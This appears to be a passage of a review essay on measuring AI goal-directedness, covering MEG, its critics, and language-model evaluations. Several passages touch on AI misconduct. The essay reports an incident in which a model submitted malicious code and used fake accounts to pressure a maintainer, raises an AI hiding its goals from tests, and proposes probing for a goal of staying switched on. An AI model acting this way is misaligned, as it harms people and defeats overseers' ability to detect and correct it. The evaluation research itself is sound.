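The original proof of the lower limit was wrong. A reader who reviewed the paper on a forum pointed out that one of the quantities in the proof could be arbitrarily negative. MacDermott agreed that the proof was "indeed nonsense", but he thought the result was still true and replaced the proof. In the new proof, the completely random policy is always among the candidates from the second step, because it is the most random way to get the utility it gets. It scores zero, so the best candidate must score at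 least zero.

The same reader worried that a system is sure to reach the upper limit only if its policy is the *unique* best or worst one for the goal. MacDermott defended this because following the only optimal policy is strong evidence of a goal, while a system could follow one of many optimal policies by accident. If the utility function gives everything the same score, every policy is optimal, and we wouldn't want to call them all goal-directed.

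MEG gives the same score to a mouse that never gets the cheese as to one that always does, because a mouse can't avoid the cheese every time unless it responds to where the cheese is. The reader liked this feature, and wanted a measure that gave high scores both to a superintelligence that shared human values and to one that wanted exactly the opposite. To tell which of the two you have, you need to know the utility function and the sign of *β* as well as the score.

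A system also scores zero for any goal it cannot influence. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test this on a grid that contains no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. They accept that MEG gives this mouse a zero, but they argue that zero is then also the highest possible score, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. That is true but harmless, because they all get the same score as random behaviour.

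In their harder case, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They say the verdict depends on what it means to "affect" the utility. The published result requires that the decisions have no causal path to the utility, and a modeller could draw one here. But the definition still gives the right score, zero, because when every policy earns the same utility, the only candidate is the random one.

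### Goals on the way to other goals

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem about instrumental goals. Normally, an agent can use something as a means without appearing to want it. For example, a driver who wants to get home takes the motorway on some days and avoids it on others, depending on the traffic, so we would predict her behaviour badly if we assumed she wanted to be on the motorway.

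The theorem identifies an exception. If a system's decisions give no further information about a target *T* once you know some intermediate variables *S*, the system's score for *S* is at least as high as its score for *T*. The authors call *S* a pseudo-terminal goal, because from the outside it looks like something the system wants for its own sake.

For the AI that calculates pi, let *T* be the number of decimals it has found by Friday night, and let *S* be the complete state of its computers on Thursday night. Suppose its decisions earlier in the week can affect Friday's total only through Thursday's state. We can then score each Thursday state by the number of decimals it leads to on average. This score is a utility function over Thursday's states that predicts the AI's decisions exactly as well as the original function over Friday's total, and some other function might predict them better.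 An agent that is pursuing a goal for next week must therefore also look as if it is pursuing one for tomorrow, so evaluators don't always have to wait for a system's long-term plans to play out.

The theorem doesn't prove that agents seek power, because it compares two scores without identifying which Thursday states the AI prefers. They might be states with more computers, or just states where the calculation is running smoothly. Power is also usually only one of several ways to achieve a goal. If *S* is only the number of computers, the condition fails, because the AI could find more decimals by improving its method instead.

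### Whether there is anything to define

In a forum discussion about defining goal-directedness, one participant argued that we shouldn't expect a formal definition of agency any more than of "table" or "democracy". They thought it would be better to treat agency as a loose cluster of traits and work out which of them matter for a given purpose.

SJ Beard similarly argues that agency is not one of the natural kinds, the categories that reflect how the world is and not just our interests. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit's view of personal identity, Beard holds that once we know all the facts about how a system makes decisions and acts on them, there is no further fact about whether it is "really" an agent. Beard worries that people who forget this start to see utility maximisation as what true agents do, and everything else as a defective version of it.

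Real preferences may not fit that ideal. In an example Beard takes from Parfit, someone might prefer being a good writer to being a bad one, and a good lawyer to a bad one, without having any preference between writing and law. A utility function would have to rank one career above the other or score them equally. The usual argument for having a utility function is that others can exploit an agent without one by leading it through a series of trades that leaves it worse off. But this person can avoid that by refusing any trade that isn't a clear improvement. Beard also worries that if developers assume AI systems will be goal-directed and train them accordingly, the assumption could come true.

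Much of this doesn't count against MEG, which rests on Dennett's intentional stance and so doesn't assume that agency is a natural kind. MacDermott and colleagues call goal-directedness one aspect of agency, and the eight dimensions in the 2023 post already look like a cluster of traits. Measuring something also doesn't require defining everything related to it. A commenter on the 2023 optimisation post compared this to length, which measures how much of an object there is without defining what an object is.

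Beard's complaint has more force against the kind of goal that MEG can detect. Another participant in the 2025 thread described a system that copies the value of one variable, *x*, into another, *y*, as an honest reporter copies facts into a newspaper. This looks like a virtue, but the goal "make *y* match *x*" doesn't describe it well, because a system with that goal might change the facts to fit the newspaper. An honest reporter never does that. Because the goal predicts some behaviour that never happens, its MEG score will be lower than the reporter's perfect consistency might suggest. If MacDermott is right that future AIs may be driven by virtues, his measure could underrate them.

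Rajcic and Søgaard raise a different difficulty, about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse's goal could be described as getting this piece of cheese, getting any cheese, eating it now, or just no longer being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective property, and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues are closer to this view than the title of the critique suggests. They say that MEG measures the *evidence* that a chosen set of variables provides about a policy's goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard don't think such measures are fundamentally misguided, provided that researchers state their assumptions up front and use the measures in suitable settings.

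One of those assumptions is that there is a single agent. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice racing for the same cheese, each watching the other. If one turns away, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) extend the behavioural approach to groups, but they address the different question of when a group counts as one agent. They say it does when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour, and they use this to compare how much collective agency different voting systems produce. They worry that several simple AI systems could accidentally form a larger agent with goals that none of them has individually, which testing each system on its own might not reveal.

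## Whether goal-directedness can be measured in trained models

MacDermott and colleagues first tried MEG on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 squares by 10. An agent starts in the top left corner and earns 10 points for reaching the top right. The rest of the top row is a cliff, and the agent loses 10 points for each cliff square it enters and 1 point for any other square. Wind carries the agent one square further up than intended three times in ten, so moving along the cliff's edge is risky. The experiments ran on a laptop and involved no language model. The researchers chose the policies themselves, so they knew roughly which ones should score well.

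They gave each policy two scores. One used the environment's reward as the goal. For the other, they used a small neural network to represent the utility function over the squares and searched for the function that best predicted the policy.

In the first experiment, the researchers varied how often the agent moved at random, from 10% to 90% of the time. Otherwise it made the best move.

| Random moves | Score for the environment's reward | Score for the best-fitting goal |
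|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores drop almost to zero, as they should, because no goal helps predict random moves. The gap between the scores in the top row is more surprising. A likely reason is that MEG models an imperfect agent as one that makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this agent is as likely to blunder next to the cliff as anywhere else. The search can find a goal under which those blunders are minor, so the 26.1 is not evidence of a second, hidden goal.

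In the second experiment, the agent always moved optimally, and the researchers made its task easier by extending the goal from one square to two, three and then four. The score for the environment's reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32.1 and 35.4.

Reaching an easier goal gives less evidence that anyone is pursuing it. Suppose a mouse chooses among ten doors. If only one has cheese behind it and the mouse goes straight there, assuming that it wants cheese predicts its choice exactly, and the mouse scores log 10, or about 2.30. If five doors have cheese, the same assumption only narrows the choice to those five, and the score falls to log 2, or about 0.69. The mouse finds cheese both times, but in the second case half of all mice choosing at random would too. In CliffWorld the second score stays high because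 the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that counts only those squares predicts its route better than the official goal does.

With a single goal square, the search found a goal that scored 34.3, although the environment's reward scored 37.8. A complete search would have found that reward or something better. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their algorithm can settle on a goal that isn't the best one, so it gives only a lower bound. This shortfall occurred on a grid of forty squares, and it could be much larger on a real system.

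### Why a low score doesn't clear a system

Evaluators can't calculate MEG from a log of past behaviour alone. A log can stand in for the system's own policy, but evaluators also have to work out how a system that did pursue the goal would act, which depends on the results of actions that nobody took. In CliffWorld they can try those actions. MacDermott and colleagues also mention a content recommender that might be trying to influence its users' preferences. Its environment includes those users, so trying other policies means trying them on people.

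The amount of computation required is another obstacle, because the algorithm has to recalculate the ideal behaviour each time it adjusts *β* or the candidate goal. MacDermott and colleagues say this may be intractable for systems with very many possible states.

The score also depends heavily on the target variables. A system can get the top score with respect to its own actions without pursuing anything else, like the mouse that always goes left. This is why MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs wouldn't be very insightful. An evaluator would have to look at what the text brings about, such as whether a customer buys something or a program runs. The target should also include the user's instruction, because an assistant that lengthens or shortens an essay as instructed will look aimless to someone who tracks only the length.

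MEG measures a system only in the situations where it was observed, so it is vulnerable to *distributional shift*, a change between those situations and later ones. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the environment. As long as the coin was always at the end of the level, the video-game agent that ran there would have scored just as well for pursuing the coin as for pursuing the end of the level. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the environment might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 conference paper, also proposes tests based on intervention, to distinguish systems that store goals from those that only appear to have them.

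A low score could therefore mean that the system has no goal, that the evaluator tracked the wrong variables, that the search missed the goal, or that the test didn't bring it out. Bengio and colleagues fear that an AI might hide its goals until it was strong enough to act on them, and such an AI would try to keep tests from bringing them out. The theorem about instrumental goals helps with an AI that has long-term plans, but only if the evaluator measures enough of the world to notice the instrumental goals before those plans are complete.

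Looking inside the system might help more. MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply MEG to utility functions that take a neural network's hidden states as input. The candidate goals would then be built from what the network represents, so the evaluator would not have to guess which features of the world matter to the system. They had not tried this by 2024, and they described reverse engineering neural networks as a field still in its infancy.

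### Whether there is an objective fact to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that either behaviour or internals can give an objective measurement of goal-directedness. They object to behavioural measures partly because of the puzzles about how finely to describe a goal. They also argue that the intentional stance rules out objectivity, because it allows several descriptions of one system to be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

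MacDermott can accept most of this. He and his co-authors start from the observer's predictions, and evaluators who choose the same variables and environment should get the same score. Goal-directedness would depend on those choices but still be measurable, just as speed can be measured relative to a frame of reference.

The critique does expose a tension in how MacDermott and colleagues describe their measure's limits. They write that MEG may be "misleadingly low" if a policy is directed at something nobody thought to measure. If the score describes only the fit with one model, it is hard to see what it could mislead us about. Their best answer, which they hint at when they discuss distributional shift, is that a true goal keeps predicting the behaviour as circumstances change. This is still a claim about prediction, so it is consistent with Dennett. But MEG doesn't yet measure whether a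 goal will keep predicting the behaviour, which is what we most want to know.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue against measuring goal-directedness from a network's internals, because different networks can implement the same goal in completely different ways and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse could learn to find cheese while representing only "something yellow". They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

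This is weak evidence that goals can't be found inside a network. The small networks only sorted points into two groups, which hardly counts as pursuing a goal. The weights also determine everything a network does, so someone could probably identify its task by running it on examples of both tasks. One way of reading weights failed, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their classifier may have been the wrong kind.

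Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had more success with a network's activations, the values it computes as it runs. They had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of up to 15 by 15 squares, and trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many of the model's errors came from an inaccurate internal map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

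That interpretation needs some caution, because the real grid still predicted the model's moves better overall than the reconstructed one did, and altering the activations at a single layer didn't reliably change its behavior. The researchers had also named the goal in the prompt. Finding where a model represents the goal square is easier than determining whether reaching it is the model's goal, and much easier than discovering a goal that nobody gave it.

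Their behavioural tests found something closer to a goal the model had not been given. When a grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

### How hard a language model tries

Arghal and colleagues cite MEG but do not use it, and there seems to be no published application of MEG to a language model from 2025 or 2026. The best-developed alternative comes from a team led by Tom Everitt, one of MacDermott's co-authors on MEG. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

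GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within the model's abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

The researchers tested this with toy blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, using a ruler that gave a slightly different reading each time. Two random blocks come to 15 cm on average. Suppose a model's accuracy at measuring single blocks implies that it could average 16.8 cm, but its towers average only 16.2 cm. Its score is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain it could have made, which is 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67. In the other tasks, the models had to work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build those towers despite random disruptions, or do all of this without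 knowing the heights in advance.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, on tasks with three, four and five blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, then started building without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

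The models kept roughly the same ranking across the four tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a stable trait. But all eight models are several generations old, and the team left out reasoning models because those models often made up the environment's replies. The results are therefore weak evidence of how goal-directed current models are.

Everitt and colleagues complain that MEG, like other earlier measures, equates goal-directedness with performance and ignores differences in capability. The mouse shows how far this is fair. If its utility is +1 with the cheese and −1 without, the two measures compare as follows:

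| Mouse | MEG | GD |
|---|---|---|
| Always gets the cheese | 0.69 | 1 |
| Could get the cheese but always avoids it | 0.69 | −1 |
| Could always get the cheese but does so 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Always follows its nose, which is right 80% of the time | 0.19 or 0.69 | 1 |

The mouse with the poor nose is trying as hard as it can, but MEG gives it the top score only if the modeller includes its unreliable sense of smell in the causal model. Otherwise, its errors look like a lack of interest in the cheese. The complaint that MEG measures performance is therefore right about weaknesses the modeller leaves out. But MEG is not the same as performance, since the mouse that never gets the cheese also gets the top score.

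For safety, the more important difference is that GD applies only to goals assigned to the model. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure goals a model picked up in training, such as finishing quickly, and that these might explain some of the low scores. MEG can in principle search for goals that nobody assigned, which an evaluator worried about a misaligned system needs to do.

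Asking a model what it would be willing to do is not a reliable way to measure its goal-directedness. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). In simulated replays of the incident, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm real people (Järviniemi, Souly et al. 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

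### What a high score would say about danger

MacDermott and colleagues don't claim that a high score means a system is dangerous. The analysis below of what their measure leaves open is not MacDermott's.

Because raw MEG scores grow with the number of decisions, a harmless system can easily score higher than a dangerous one. A thermostat that chooses between on and off every minute makes 1,440 decisions a day. If the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees predicts all of them, the thermostat scores about 1,000. An AI that took over a power grid with ten yes-or-no decisions couldn't score more than 6.9. Dividing each score by its maximum would remove this distortion, but then both systems could score 100%. Either way, a regulatory limit on MEG that was low enough to rule out the AI could also rule out the thermostat.

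The score doesn't measure whether the goal is bad, since a system that reliably protects patients can score the same as one that reliably harms them.

It also doesn't show how far ahead an AI's goals extend. An AI with a goal for next year will seem to pursue goals for tomorrow, and so will an AI that cares only about tomorrow, but the second has much less reason to spend months gaining power. To tell them apart, the evaluator would need situations in which doing well tomorrow means doing worse next year.

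MEG measures how well a goal predicts a system's choices in the test environment. It doesn't measure capability, or what the system could do with more options. A chess program can pursue checkmate perfectly and be unable to do anything else. A system that pursues a harmful goal rather erratically could still do enormous damage if it had access to the right machines.

A single overall score is thus a poor guide to danger, but scores for particular goals could be more useful. Everitt and colleagues observe that many ethical principles call for only partial goal-directedness. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. An evaluator could give a trading system opportunities for profitable fraud and compare how well the goals "make money" and "make money honestly" predict its behaviour. The same method would work for the goal of staying switched on. If that goal predicted a system's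 behaviour well even when its task required it to shut down, its developers would have a specific reason to worry.
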